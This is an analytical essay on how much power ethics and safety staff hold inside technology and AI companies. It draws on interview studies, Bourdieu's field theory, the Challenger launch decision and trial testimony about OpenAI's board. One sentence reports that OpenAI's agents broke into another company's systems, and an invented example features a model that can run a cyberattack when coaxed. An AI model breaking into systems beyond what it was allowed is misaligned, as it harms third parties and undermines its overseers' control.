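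Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published the earliest of the four in 2019. According to Than's summary, *Owning Ethics* (2020), they interviewed 17 "ethics owners", people whose formal job was to deal with ethics in their company or industry, studied documents and observed the work. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry. The first, meritocracy, is that talented engineers are the best people to solve the ethical problems of their own products. The second, technological solutionism, is that technology can fix social problems, so ethics turns into checklists and metrics. The third, market fundamentalism, is that a company should not do ethics work that reduces its profits, particularly if competitors are not doing it.

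Metcalf and his co-authors saw two dangers in this. The first is that a company may create procedures that make ethical failures seem a normal part of business. The second is that companies may copy each other's responses to famous scandals and neglect the less dramatic harms their products do every day. The second danger is some reason for caution about safety frameworks, because developers borrow heavily from each other's frameworks and concentrate on extreme events.

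In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues focused more on how companies make decisions. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, Rakova's team identified two main obstacles: companies had weak decision-making structures that held nobody accountable, and they chose which problems to work on haphazardly, usually in response to events.

Ali and colleagues then examined how such obstacles affect daily work. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars. Four of the interviewees were machine-learning workers without an ethics role, whom the researchers included to learn how people outside that role saw ethics staff.

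Most ethics staff said that colleagues were friendly and wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the schedule and the resources, and one former ethics worker said that no vice-president would defend a team that got in the way of somebody's launch. Companies also rewarded teams for revenue or numbers of users, and ethics staff could rarely show a comparable gain. Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

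Ali and colleagues interviewed a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team and bristled at the suggestion. He said fairness issues rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ahlawat and colleagues asked more directly whether ethics work changed products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people at eight companies, five that served businesses and three in social media. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. They left out legal and policy staff, as well as researchers who had no contact with products.

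Their main finding is that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem may delay a launch or remove a feature that customers want, whereas measuring it rarely disrupts anyone's work. An applied scientist described the instructions for one important product, due to ship in three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ethics staff could find even measurement difficult. One product team did not give them access to a version of the system that matched what customers used, so they had to write their own programs to collect data from the system. Release dates were sometimes secret. Several interviewees who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company already knew about problems that made the news after a launch, but nobody had prioritized fixing them.

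Many of the interviewees, however, did not think they should have the final say. They saw their role as supplying information, and believed that product managers were better placed to weigh an ethical risk against cost and usefulness to customers. This complicates the sceptical view a little, because the role of someone who wants only to advise, and whose advice gets a fair hearing, is not necessarily symbolic, even if they lose most arguments.

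The interviews are also limited because ethics staff may remember the arguments they lost more vividly than the ones they won, and researchers rarely heard the product team's account of the same dispute. On the other hand, some of the worst experiences may be missing, because many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined due to confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The studies are weak evidence of how often influence succeeds, though they are good evidence of how it works.

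### How staff without authority get their way

Ethics staff without authority have to persuade people, and they usually start by finding allies. A trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Staff also looked for sympathetic executives, who could supply money and people and take their side in negotiations over a launch.

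Relying on relationships with product teams worked, but it was slow and unreliable. Ethics staff tended to work with teams that already cared about ethics, while the teams most in need of advice could avoid them. Asking engineers for too much help could damage these relationships, and a reorganisation could end them.

Staff also tied ethics to numbers that managers already watched. Some agreed on shared targets with product teams. Others added fairness measures to the system engineers used to compare two versions of a product, so the results appeared next to the commercial ones. This made testing routine and spared the ethics team from visiting every product team in person. But as one of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

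Relying on numbers also caused problems. At a company that depended on keeping users engaged, an intern had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restraining it. Showing this would have required predicting the future, and he never saw anyone do it. Engineers who received a fairness tool wanted to know what score counted as a pass, but neither the law nor the research gave a clear answer.

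Some staff avoided the word "ethics" and talked about product quality instead. A model that makes fewer mistakes for some groups of customers is a better product, so the product team has its own reason to fix those mistakes. This approach works well for problems that affect many customers, such as a chatbot that invents facts, but much less well when the harm falls on a small group or on people who don't use the product. For instance, an engineer who wanted to promote local civic content could not persuade a product team to spend time on something that would barely affect its main targets.

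Ahlawat and colleagues found that invoking the law was the most effective tactic. Product managers might dispute a prediction of social harm, but they took the risk of an expensive lawsuit seriously. One interviewee said that if a lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". This is some evidence against Frimpong's hypothesis, because here regulation gave weak internal staff more control over products. But relying on the law also narrowed the idea of ethics. One team stopped working on transparency and on explaining its models when it moved to legal compliance, and a member felt that the team now served the company better than the people who used its products.

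Bad publicity could be just as persuasive, but only briefly. During elections, unrest or a scandal, ethics staff could make changes that product teams would normally have resisted. During one such period, an engineer built a tool to identify sensitive content and later turned it into a lasting project. More often, companies chose a quick fix. Before one set of public demonstrations, a company introduced a list of blocked words so hastily that it broke other systems.

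These tactics can give staff real influence without formal authority, but most work only when ethical work also serves another company goal. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it clearly harmed the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term "minimum viable product", the simplest working version a company can launch.

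These tactics often put the people who relied on them at a disadvantage. Building relationships took time away from testing. Promotions depended on commercial targets, so helping to delay a launch could harm a career. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to report it. He said there were "really no protections in place for me". Several interviewees thought the pressure was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, who often cared most about discrimination because they had experienced it. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after taking part.

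### Why good employees may not be enough

The interviews leave open why a company with so many sympathetic employees behaves differently as a whole. One explanation is that companies select the people who work for them. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a project that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but where people's estimates of the risk vary widely. A company that hires people with low estimates will end up with a staff who honestly believe the project is safe. This can happen without anyone lying or intending to filter out the pessimists, who may not apply in the first place.

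Promotions can strengthen the effect if they go to people who speed up launches. An engineer who refuses alone to work on a project also seems to achieve nothing, because the company can replace them and continue. A large group that refused together might succeed, but its members would have to trust each other to go through with it.

The essay presents these mechanisms as possibilities, and its author says that they don't give a full picture of how AI companies behave. Some evidence comes from a commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee and agrees that selection is real, because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company and some who do join leave because of stress. The same commenter says that promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company, so safety research does much better if it also improves the model or prevents an embarrassing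 failure in a current product. Ethics staff elsewhere said something very similar about product quality and bad publicity.

However, the commenter doubts that OpenAI keeps employees ignorant by dividing up information, and says that people are rarely fired for caring about extinction and that most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. This is one person's impression, so it can't show how large these effects are, but it suggests that a company can lose its critics without dismissing them. Another commenter points out that many employees stay because they think their company would use its power better than a rival would. These employees may be right, though employees of rival companies seem to think the same about their own.

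The other common explanation is investor pressure. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and a developer usually has to get the money for it from investors or large technology companies, who expect a return. If a developer repeatedly held back finished models, its backers could put their money into a competitor instead. A chief executive who cares about safety might then conclude that the company has to keep releasing models to have any influence. On this argument, a safety body can survive for years as long as it doesn't cost the investors much.

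*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* takes the financial logic to its extreme with a hypothetical company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market. Judged on its finances alone, the company should take the gamble, because the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. The essay acknowledges that real companies also respond to law, reputation and their employees' consciences. But milder versions of the pressure do appear in the interviews by Ali and colleagues, who found that senior managers set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind.

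Investors may also have reasons to want caution, since a serious accident could destroy the value of their shares. OpenAI slowed its training in 2026 while it prepared new safeguards. A sceptic would answer that OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so carrying on as normal would have been expensive too. That is fair, but it means investor pressure does not always favour speed.

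The remedy depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If selection is the main problem, a company could address it by hiring more worried people and protecting those who object. If investors are the main problem, even a company full of such people would eventually face the same demand for revenue, and only a rule that also applied to its competitors would remove the pressure.

### How symbolic bodies can gain substance

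The best reply to the sceptics is that a formal body can come to serve a different purpose from the one management created it for. A company may appoint an ethics team for appearances, but the people it hires can take the job seriously. They can quote the company's own principles back to managers, collect evidence and build alliances until the official policy begins to affect daily work. Sociologists call such people institutional entrepreneurs because they try to change an organisation's rules from within, often with few resources.

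The strongest evidence for this comes from reviews that product teams must pass before a release. At some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, these reviews began as a voluntary service, and staff had to ask product teams to take part. Senior management later made them compulsory. The slow start gave the ethics team time to work out a good procedure and product teams time to get used to it. One company ran the review alongside its existing checks for privacy, security and accessibility, which made it seem like an ordinary part of a launch.

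Where companies had developed the process furthest, named people had to approve a product at several stages. Teams expected the review, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. They also had to hand over test results and risk assessments, and some senior managers read these closely enough to ask whether the team had picked only the favourable data. Reviewers could insist on the most important changes before launch and schedule others for a later version. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a similar process, in which an early assessment identified sensitive uses of AI and a committee then had to approve them.

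Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that formal release procedures gave ethics teams more power in negotiations. That power may extend only to changes the product team is willing to accept. In a dispute over one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers, but the product team regarded them as an important selling point. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

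This evidence is limited. The applied scientist who said their findings would not matter worked at a company that already had well-defined ethical guidelines and release procedures. The evidence also comes from staff accounts rather than a comparison of products before and after companies introduced the reviews. Managers who make a review compulsory may already care more about ethics than most, so some of the effect may be due to them rather than the procedure.

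Companies have a longer record of internal oversight in privacy than in AI. They appointed chief privacy officers, carried out internal audits and hired privacy engineers. But Waldman argues that privacy staff had so little contact with product design that their work ended up serving the companies' interest in collecting data. A review that at first constrains a company can turn into paperwork if the people who run it are never in a position to say no.

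*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners, reports that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, but that staff often still lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well.

Safety frameworks at the leading AI developers already make safety teams' tests part of the release process, an advantage that many of these ethics staff spent years trying to obtain. It is less clear whether anyone independent checks that this happens as written. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that internal and external checks at these developers concentrate on narrow technical questions. There is little evidence that they extend to company-wide risk management or compliance with the company's own safety framework.

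## Bourdieu's theory of fields and capital, applied to a company

Some of the ethics staff in the interview studies won arguments they had no formal authority to decide, while colleagues with similar jobs lost nearly all of their arguments. Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002), whose subjects included schools, artists and the housing market, would have asked what resources each of them brought to the argument, and how much the people they had to persuade valued those resources. Their companies' rules don't explain the difference, and neither does the idea that ethics roles are symbolic, since that would apply equally to all of them.

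### Field, capital and habitus

A field, in Bourdieu's sense, is an arena with its own stakes and rules in which people compete from unequal positions. Physicists compete for the recognition of other physicists, and companies compete for profits. In *The Social Structures of the Economy* (2005), Bourdieu describes an industry as a field where companies with different resources fight to keep or change their relative strength. Each company makes its own decisions, but its position limits its options. The strongest companies can often set the pace at which new products appear, and their rivals have to respond.

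Capital is any resource that gives someone power in a field. It takes time to build up and tends to last, so people enter each new contest with what they gained or inherited before it. *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) contrasts social life with roulette, where anyone can get rich on the next spin and earlier spins make no difference.

Economic capital is money and anything that can be converted directly into it. Cultural capital is knowledge and skill. Some of it is in a researcher's head and took her years to acquire, some is in objects such as books and instruments, and some takes the form of qualifications, which let an employer compare strangers without testing them. Social capital is the help people can get through their connections. It depends on how many people they can call on and how much capital those people have. Symbolic capital is any of these resources when other people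 treat it as a sign of merit. Colleagues may defer to a famous scientist because they assume she is right, without thinking about the schooling and contacts that helped make her famous.

People can convert one kind of capital into another, but this takes work, and they may lose some of the value. Bourdieu wrote of conversion rates, like those between currencies. A degree helps to fix the rate between knowledge and money, though a degree is worth less when too many people have one. Connections have no such certificate, and a friend in government can help in an emergency only if someone has kept up the friendship for years. The friend may still decline.

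Bourdieu also noticed a problem for employers who need experts. A company can buy machines, but it also needs the knowledge to use them, which it can't separate from the people who have it. If it appears to have bought those people too, outsiders stop treating their approval as independent. An AI developer faces this problem when it pays a respected scientist to join an advisory board, because the scientist's approval is most useful to the company when the scientist seems free to withhold it.

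Bourdieu expected experts to gain strength as a group when production depended more on their knowledge, unless the owners could make them compete with each other. Leading AI developers depend heavily on a small number of researchers, which ought to give those researchers unusual power. But a safety researcher who objects to a launch may be competing for promotion and computing time with colleagues who don't.

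Habitus is a set of lasting dispositions, formed by experience, that make some choices seem natural. An engineer who has spent ten years at companies that release software early and repair it later may regard a two-week delay as a failure before hearing the reason for it. A colleague who used to work in aviation safety may be uneasy about launching with an unexplained test result. Neither has to deliberate to react this way, and each may find the other unreasonable.

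Fields also differ in their autonomy, which is how far their members judge each other by the field's own standards instead of those of politicians, customers or investors. Painters and writers depended on patrons for centuries, and Bourdieu dated art's emergence as a relatively autonomous field to the mid-nineteenth century. *How Fields Vary*, a survey of research on fields, adds that autonomy comes in different kinds. French journalism, for example, is closer to politics than American journalism, which is closer to the market. Dependence on one outside group can also reduce dependence on another, as when newspapers used income from readers and advertisers to free themselves from political patrons.

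Bourdieu warned that people in an autonomous field may turn inward and pursue their own interests. A safety team that cared only about the opinion of other safety researchers would be harder for management to pressure, but it might spend its time on problems that impress those researchers and have little to do with the next release.

### A company as a field

Bourdieu thought that a company "itself functions as a field", in which people with different kinds of power compete and a crisis can push them into alliances. He was objecting to economists who treat a company as a single decision-maker trying to maximise its profit. On Bourdieu's view, a statement such as "OpenAI decided to release the model" would be shorthand for the result of a contest among researchers, product managers, lawyers and executives. The company also has a position in the larger field of AI developers, where it competes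 for customers, computing power and staff.

In 2008 the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Victoria Johnson tried to turn this idea into a research programme. They complained that scholars of organisations had borrowed the concepts of field and capital separately and mostly ignored habitus, although Bourdieu meant the three to work together. A resource has value only in a particular field, and habitus affects how people use it. Emirbayer and Johnson therefore proposed studying each organisation both as a member of larger fields and as a field in its own right. For a safety committee, this would mean reading its charter and also finding out how its members came to think about risk and how much their reputations count inside the company.

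Vaughan (2008), in *Bourdieu and organizations*, agreed with their aim but thought they gave too little guidance on how to achieve it. The full theory requires evidence about the history of a field, the structure of an organisation and the thinking of individuals, and few researchers have the training or data for all three. She cited a count showing that only 21 of the 235 articles that mentioned Bourdieu in four leading American sociology journals between 1980 and 2004 used all his main concepts together.

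Vaughan recommended detailed case studies and gave her own research on the space shuttle *Challenger* as her example. NASA launched the shuttle in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could affect the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and it broke apart. NASA had seen damage to these seals repeatedly over the previous five years. When the damage first appeared, engineers identified a cause, took corrective action and classified the boosters as an acceptable risk for the next flight. As this pattern repeated, more serious damage came to seem routine. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers did not think they were breaking any rules, because their training and their employer had taught them to expect faults in an experimental vehicle and compromises over cost and schedule.

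On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the forecast. Thirty-four people joined the teleconference. The NASA manager responsible for the boosters disputed nearly every point of the engineers' analysis. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, and its senior staff asked for a private discussion. They then decided, without giving the engineers a vote, to recommend launching. When they returned, they presented the decision as Thiokol's new position and did not mention how they had reached it. The NASA manager asked for further comments, and nobody objected.

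Vaughan explains the outcome mainly by the symbolic capital attached to the manager's position. People at NASA respected hierarchy, so his judgement outweighed the engineers' expertise. Position also affected who spoke. Some engineers had test data on the seals but kept quiet because they no longer worked on the boosters and thought their information might be out of date. The engineers who had objected never learned that colleagues at other sites agreed with them.

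The case is awkward for Rosenbacke and colleagues' comparison with a rocket launch, because the engineers did say "no-go" and their own managers overruled them that night.

Vaughan concludes that the case confirms Bourdieu's theory, but the case supports some parts of the theory better than others. The manager with the most symbolic capital also had formal authority over the booster project, and the engineers had no vote, so formal authority alone would predict the same result. The engineers had also prepared their charts in a hurry, and the data did not adequately support their recommendation. They might have prevailed with better evidence. Vaughan also did not know how much money or how many connections the participants had, although neither seemed to affect the discussion directly.

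The evidence on habitus is stronger. NASA made changes after losing the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but the official investigation into the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 found many of the same causes. An AI developer could likewise adopt a stricter safety framework while its staff kept treating familiar warning signs as normal.

### Where safety staff get their standing

Safety researchers can arrive at a company with capital that the company did not give them. Many belong to a community that began to form in the early 2000s around the fear that AI could cause human extinction, and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members meet on web forums and through career-advice programmes, publish forecasts and research, and compete for prizes. They have taken jobs at AI developers, universities and policy organisations, so a researcher who becomes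 well known in the community may have contacts in all of them.

Those contacts are social capital, because a friend at a rival developer may offer a job and a friend in government may pass on a warning. A good reputation in the community is symbolic capital, because a warning from someone with a record of careful work is harder to dismiss. The community probably also influences habitus. Someone who has spent years discussing unlikely but enormous disasters may find it obvious that a 2% risk should stop a launch.

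This standing may convert poorly into influence elsewhere. A product manager who has never read the forums may not know that the safety lead is famous there. Researchers who focus on present harms such as discrimination often dispute the community's priorities.

The community also depends on outside money. In 2022 it received large grants from the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but the fund closed that year when FTX went bankrupt. AI developers employ many of the people whose opinions affect a safety researcher's reputation. A researcher who publicly criticises a developer could therefore gain prestige with one part of the community and lose it with another.

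Executives, too, compete in several fields at once and may follow different rules in each. In *Practicing Capitals Across Fields*, Anesa, Chalkias and colleagues (2019) compared how corporate executives approach tax and philanthropy. They argue that different kinds of capital lead the same people to adopt seemingly contradictory strategies. The chief executive of an AI developer might similarly warn scientists about the dangers of AI while promising investors an early launch.

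If Anesa and colleagues are right, the chief executive could be sincere both times, because the two audiences reward different things. A sceptic would probably call the behaviour decoupling, or hypocrisy. Even if the chief executive is sincere, the safety team would still be unwise to rely on the morning's speech when it asks for a delay.

### A disputed release

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model in ten days. The safety team finds that the model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish with a little coaxing, and the safety lead wants to postpone the release for two weeks to test a new safeguard. Under company rules, she can request a delay in writing, and the chief executive must reply but may refuse. The table shows what four people bring to the dispute.

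| Person | Economic capital | Cultural capital | Social capital | Symbolic capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Many shares, and control of all budgets | Knows the finances and the competition | Investors, directors and officials | Founded a successful company |
| Chief scientist | Many shares, and a large allocation of computing power | Knows how the company trained the model | Most of the research staff | Made famous discoveries |
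| Safety lead | A small budget that the chief executive sets | Knows the test results best | Safety researchers at rivals and in government | Respected by safety researchers, but less known to product staff |
| Outside adviser | A fee from the company | Knows about past cyberattacks, but little about this model | Former colleagues in government | Has a public reputation for independence |

The chief executive has the right to decide and the strongest overall position, but he can't judge the test result himself, and the chief scientist can. Once the chief scientist calls the result serious, product managers who would have argued with the safety lead don't, because they treat that opinion as reason enough. Scientific reputation turns into influence this way. The safety lead knows this, so she visits the chief scientist before she writes her request.

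She might also threaten to leave. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $20 million in sales. If she left and some of her colleagues followed, the next model would be late, costing the company $100 million. If the chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that she will go, refusing her request has an expected cost of $30 million, so the delay is cheaper. If he puts the chance at 10%, the expected cost is $10 million, so refusing is cheaper.

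The threat therefore works only if he believes it, which is more likely if a rival wants to hire her, her colleagues are loyal to her and she can afford to leave. It is also hard to use twice, because a safety lead who threatens to resign every month soon loses credibility, and one who does resign won't be there for the next dispute.

The outside adviser can't delay anything, and the company can end the adviser's contract whenever it likes. But dismissing the adviser in the week before a disputed launch would draw attention to the dispute. The company would also lose the appearance of independent approval, which was the main thing it was paying for. The adviser can use this risk to get a hearing, though perhaps not a delay.

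Now suppose the safety lead is someone who joined six months ago, is little known outside the company, and needs his job to stay in the country. He submits the same request under the same rule. The chief scientist is too busy to see him, and the chief executive refuses the request that evening.

Outside events can also change what everyone's resources are worth. Bourdieu made this point about industries, where a new competitor or technology alters the position of companies that have done nothing differently. He thought changes within a field often come from its relations with the outside, most importantly the state. The next table applies this idea to the release.

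| Event | Who probably gains | Who probably loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model causes an accident | The safety lead, if she warned about it, and the adviser, whose approval now reassures customers | The chief executive, whose assurances people trust less, and the safety lead, if she approved that model |
| A rival launches a similar model | The chief executive and product managers, who can point to customers leaving | The safety lead, because each day of delay costs more |
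| A new law requires developers to document their tests | The safety lead, who has the records, and the company's lawyers | The chief scientist, whose word no longer replaces a document |

A rival's launch might raise the cost of a two-week delay from $20 million to $50 million. The chief executive would then refuse the delay even if he still saw a 30% chance of losing the safety lead. If the rival's model caused a serious accident a week later, customers might become more patient and the cost could fall again. The company's own release rules would be the same in both cases. The law is a less clear example because it adds a rule from outside, but it doesn't specify who should win this argument. It could even strengthen the lawyers and weaken the safety lead if the chief executive decided that complete paperwork was enough.

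### What Bourdieu predicts that the other views do not

On Bourdieu's theory, the two safety leads' identical right to object has more effect when the person using it has a reputation, allies and another job to go to. Someone who judges the company by its written powers would rate the two leads equally, since both may ask for a delay but not insist on one. A sceptic would expect both to lose unless the delay did the company little harm.

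The same should be true of stronger powers. A committee with a veto may hesitate to use it if its members have little standing with the researchers who explain the test results to them. If an unknown chair replaced a famous one, the committee could become weaker without any change to its charter.

Bourdieu's theory also implies that influence can shift when a resource gains or loses value, even if the rules and people stay the same. This prediction is less distinctive, because sceptics also expect companies to make concessions after a scandal. But if a company only wants to look careful, as sceptics suppose, an accident should help the most visible safety body. Bourdieu's theory implies that the accident should help the people who hold the resources it has made more valuable. For example, if the company needs someone to explain the failure to regulators, the chief executive may turn to an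 engineer with good government contacts and ignore the official committee.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics complain that a theory with this many concepts can explain any result afterwards. A follower of Bourdieu can cite the safety lead's scientific reputation if she gets her delay, or the chief executive's money if she doesn't. The sociologist Dylan Riley similarly argued that Bourdieu's work on class and taste defined class so loosely that almost any difference in taste between two groups would seem to support the theory.

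According to *A Defense of Bourdieu* (2018), Riley also claimed that sociologists like Bourdieu because his theory legitimises academics' privileges and lets them treat changing their own consciousness as a substitute for changing society. His opponents, Johan Heilbron and George Steinmetz, replied that he had distorted Bourdieu's work and ignored essential parts of it. In *Science and Politics* (2018), Riley maintained that conditions in universities explain Bourdieu's popularity better than the theory's explanatory power does. Even if he is right about universities, the theory could still be true. His objection about evidence is more relevant to AI developers, because outsiders usually hear about a dispute only after it has ended.

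Michael Burawoy, who also took part in this exchange, took a middle position. In *Making Sense of Bourdieu* (2018), he recalls that he first ignored Bourdieu, then tried to demolish his work, and finally absorbed some of it critically. An analyst of AI developers could likewise use Bourdieu's ideas about capital without accepting his theory of social class. Emirbayer and Johnson would object that borrowing a single concept loses the connections that make the theory useful. Vaughan is more open to such borrowing, because trying one concept in a new setting can show more precisely what it means.

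Making predictions is the best answer to the charge that the theory can explain any outcome. *How Fields Vary* warns against research that only looks for data to confirm that its own concepts are useful, and recommends turning the differences between theories into competing hypotheses. A researcher could record how much capital of each kind people at a developer hold before a dispute begins, and use the theory to predict who will prevail. If safety leads with strong reputations and good job offers won delays no more often than other safety leads with the same formal rights, Bourdieu's theory would be wrong about something important.

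However, it would be hard to measure how much capital each person holds. Budgets, shares and scientific citations are easy to count, but nobody knows how many citations equal a ten-year friendship with the chief executive. A researcher who inferred these relative values from the result of the dispute could not then use them to explain that result without circular reasoning.

Earlier studies offer limited help. *Pierre Bourdieu in management and organization studies* (Sieweke, 2014) examined 352 articles that cited Bourdieu in nine leading management journals up to 2012. Capital was the concept they cited most, but 47% of the references to particular forms of capital were to social capital and only 18% were to symbolic capital, which the release example relies on heavily.

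Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying changes. If an unknown safety lead replaces a well-known one and has the same rights, the holder of the post fairly clearly has less symbolic capital than before, even if nobody can say how much less. Researchers could test the theory without an exchange rate by comparing how the company treated the two leads' requests. One such comparison would prove little, since the models and the market would also have changed, but a pattern across several developers would be more convincing.

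Ordinary bargaining theory explains why people with better alternatives get more of what they want, and it is enough for the calculation about the safety lead's threat. Bourdieu's theory is more useful where nobody is bargaining. It helps to explain why product managers stop arguing when the chief scientist speaks, or why an engineer with relevant test data says nothing during a teleconference.

A company may also not be a field at all. *How Fields Vary* reserves the term for people who take each other into account in a specialised or professional practice, such as art or science. AI safety research would fit this definition better than OpenAI would. The distinction matters because a chief executive can dismiss a safety lead for disagreeing, which physicists can't normally do to each other. Bourdieu called the extreme case, in which one side has almost ended the struggle, an "apparatus",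 though he doubted that any real organisation ever reached it. The closer a developer comes to that extreme, the more its formal chain of command will explain, and the less useful it will be to study the capital of people who can't use it.

Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam set out a rival theory of fields in 2012. Like Bourdieu, they describe contests between established groups and challengers, but they pay more attention to cooperation. They argue that socially skilled people can persuade others to act together by giving them a shared purpose, even when they have few resources. A safety lead, for example, might win a dispute over a launch by convincing engineers and lawyers that careful launches are part of what makes the company worth working for. Fligstein and McAdam also expect a field's official oversight bodies to serve mainly its dominant groups, which is close to the sceptics' view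 of safety committees.

A follower of Bourdieu could reply that persuasion depends on capital too, because people listen more readily to some speakers than to others. That is plausible, but it comes close to using "capital" as a name for whatever worked. The alliances that ethics staff described to interviewers could fit either theory. The evidence would favour Fligstein and McAdam if, in several cases, a newcomer with no reputation, no powerful friends and no other job offers still built a coalition and delayed a launch the company badly wanted.

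### The missing study of AI developers

No published study appears to have applied the whole of Bourdieu's theory to safety staff inside an AI developer. *Power struggles in the MNC* (2019) applies it to the boards of multinational companies and connects disputes on the board with struggles elsewhere in the company and outside it. This approach could be a good starting point for research on a board's safety committee.

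The closest work on AI is probably *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), by Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, who sent questionnaires to twelve decision-makers in universities, government, business and civil society. The respondents included a senator, a rabbi and a person who designs responsible AI frameworks at a large company. Most felt able to bring about change in their organisations, including some in very traditional ones. But the paper uses a different theory from Bourdieu's, in which a field consists of all the organisations and people involved with a topic, and competition for capital is not central. Respondents also described their own power, which they may overestimate, and their answers can't show whose opinion prevailed when colleagues disagreed.

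To test this directly, researchers would need a developer to let them follow several disputed releases from the first test result to the final decision. Few companies have much reason to allow this. Court cases and official inquiries may be better sources. Vaughan could reconstruct the *Challenger* teleconference in detail because the government commission that investigated the accident made more than 200,000 NASA documents available at the National Archives.

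## OpenAI: what its boards and committees have stopped or failed to stop

A lawsuit has given outsiders a smaller version of that record for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued Altman and the company, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. At the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in the spring of 2026, former directors, executives and safety staff testified about several disputes that OpenAI had kept private. The federal jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claim about the charity, so it settles little about whether any particular model skipped a safety review.

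The witnesses were not neutral. Musk's lawyers called some of them, including a former employee whose team OpenAI had closed. The directors who still serve at OpenAI have the opposite interest, because they want people to think their oversight works. The testimony is most convincing where witnesses on different sides give the same account.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the whole company, used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Investors and employees had no vote. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2025) describes a "mass employee revolt" and Altman's brief stint at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

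The directors complained about Altman's honesty, not about a particular model. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight and what senior managers were telling it, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who also sat on the board, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president.

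Altman quickly set up what he described to the magazine as a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and he said his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman says he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back, which thezvi thinks is hard to reconcile with the magazine's account.

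The board had clear authority to remove Altman but little other leverage. Most of the staff supported him, and so did Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI with computing power. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the company but lost most of its employees and angered Microsoft. They also had trouble explaining their decision. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

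Bourdieu's theory would predict roughly this outcome when the holders of a veto have little standing with the people it affects. No charter can make employees stay, so a board that plans to dismiss a popular chief executive needs their support, or at least their patience, as well as the votes. A defender of written powers could reply, perhaps rightly, that nobody overruled the directors, who gave way themselves, and that they might have kept more of the staff by publishing their evidence on the first day.

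OpenAI once had an informal check on its chief executive too. When Altman took the job, he told Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down if they both asked him to. All three confirm this, though Brockman calls the promise informal. Directors were alarmed when they later learned of it. In 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman to go but Brockman sided with Altman, so the condition was never met.

After Altman's return, two independent directors resigned and OpenAI replaced them. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The new board promised an inquiry into Altman's dismissal. According to Tech Brew's summary of the same *New Yorker* investigation, the inquiry produced no written report and Altman's allies came to fill the board. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return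 had received an oral briefing on the inquiry, but a person with direct knowledge told the *New Yorker* that this was a lie.

Both sides agree on the order of events, but the motives are still disputed. The episode is a limited test of safety oversight because the directors were not trying to stop a release. It probably weakened any later director's threat to dismiss Altman, because everyone knows his dismissal was reversed.

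Employees have also used the threat of leaving against management. According to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's executives once discussed raising money by making national governments compete to fund the company. They dropped the plan after several employees, who had no formal authority over it, talked about quitting. Hedley, who opposed the plan, thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan, though thezvi finds the reporting that he was serious quite well documented. In 2023, when most of the staff supported Altman, the same threat defeated the board even though it had full formal authority.

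### Releases and the joint safety board

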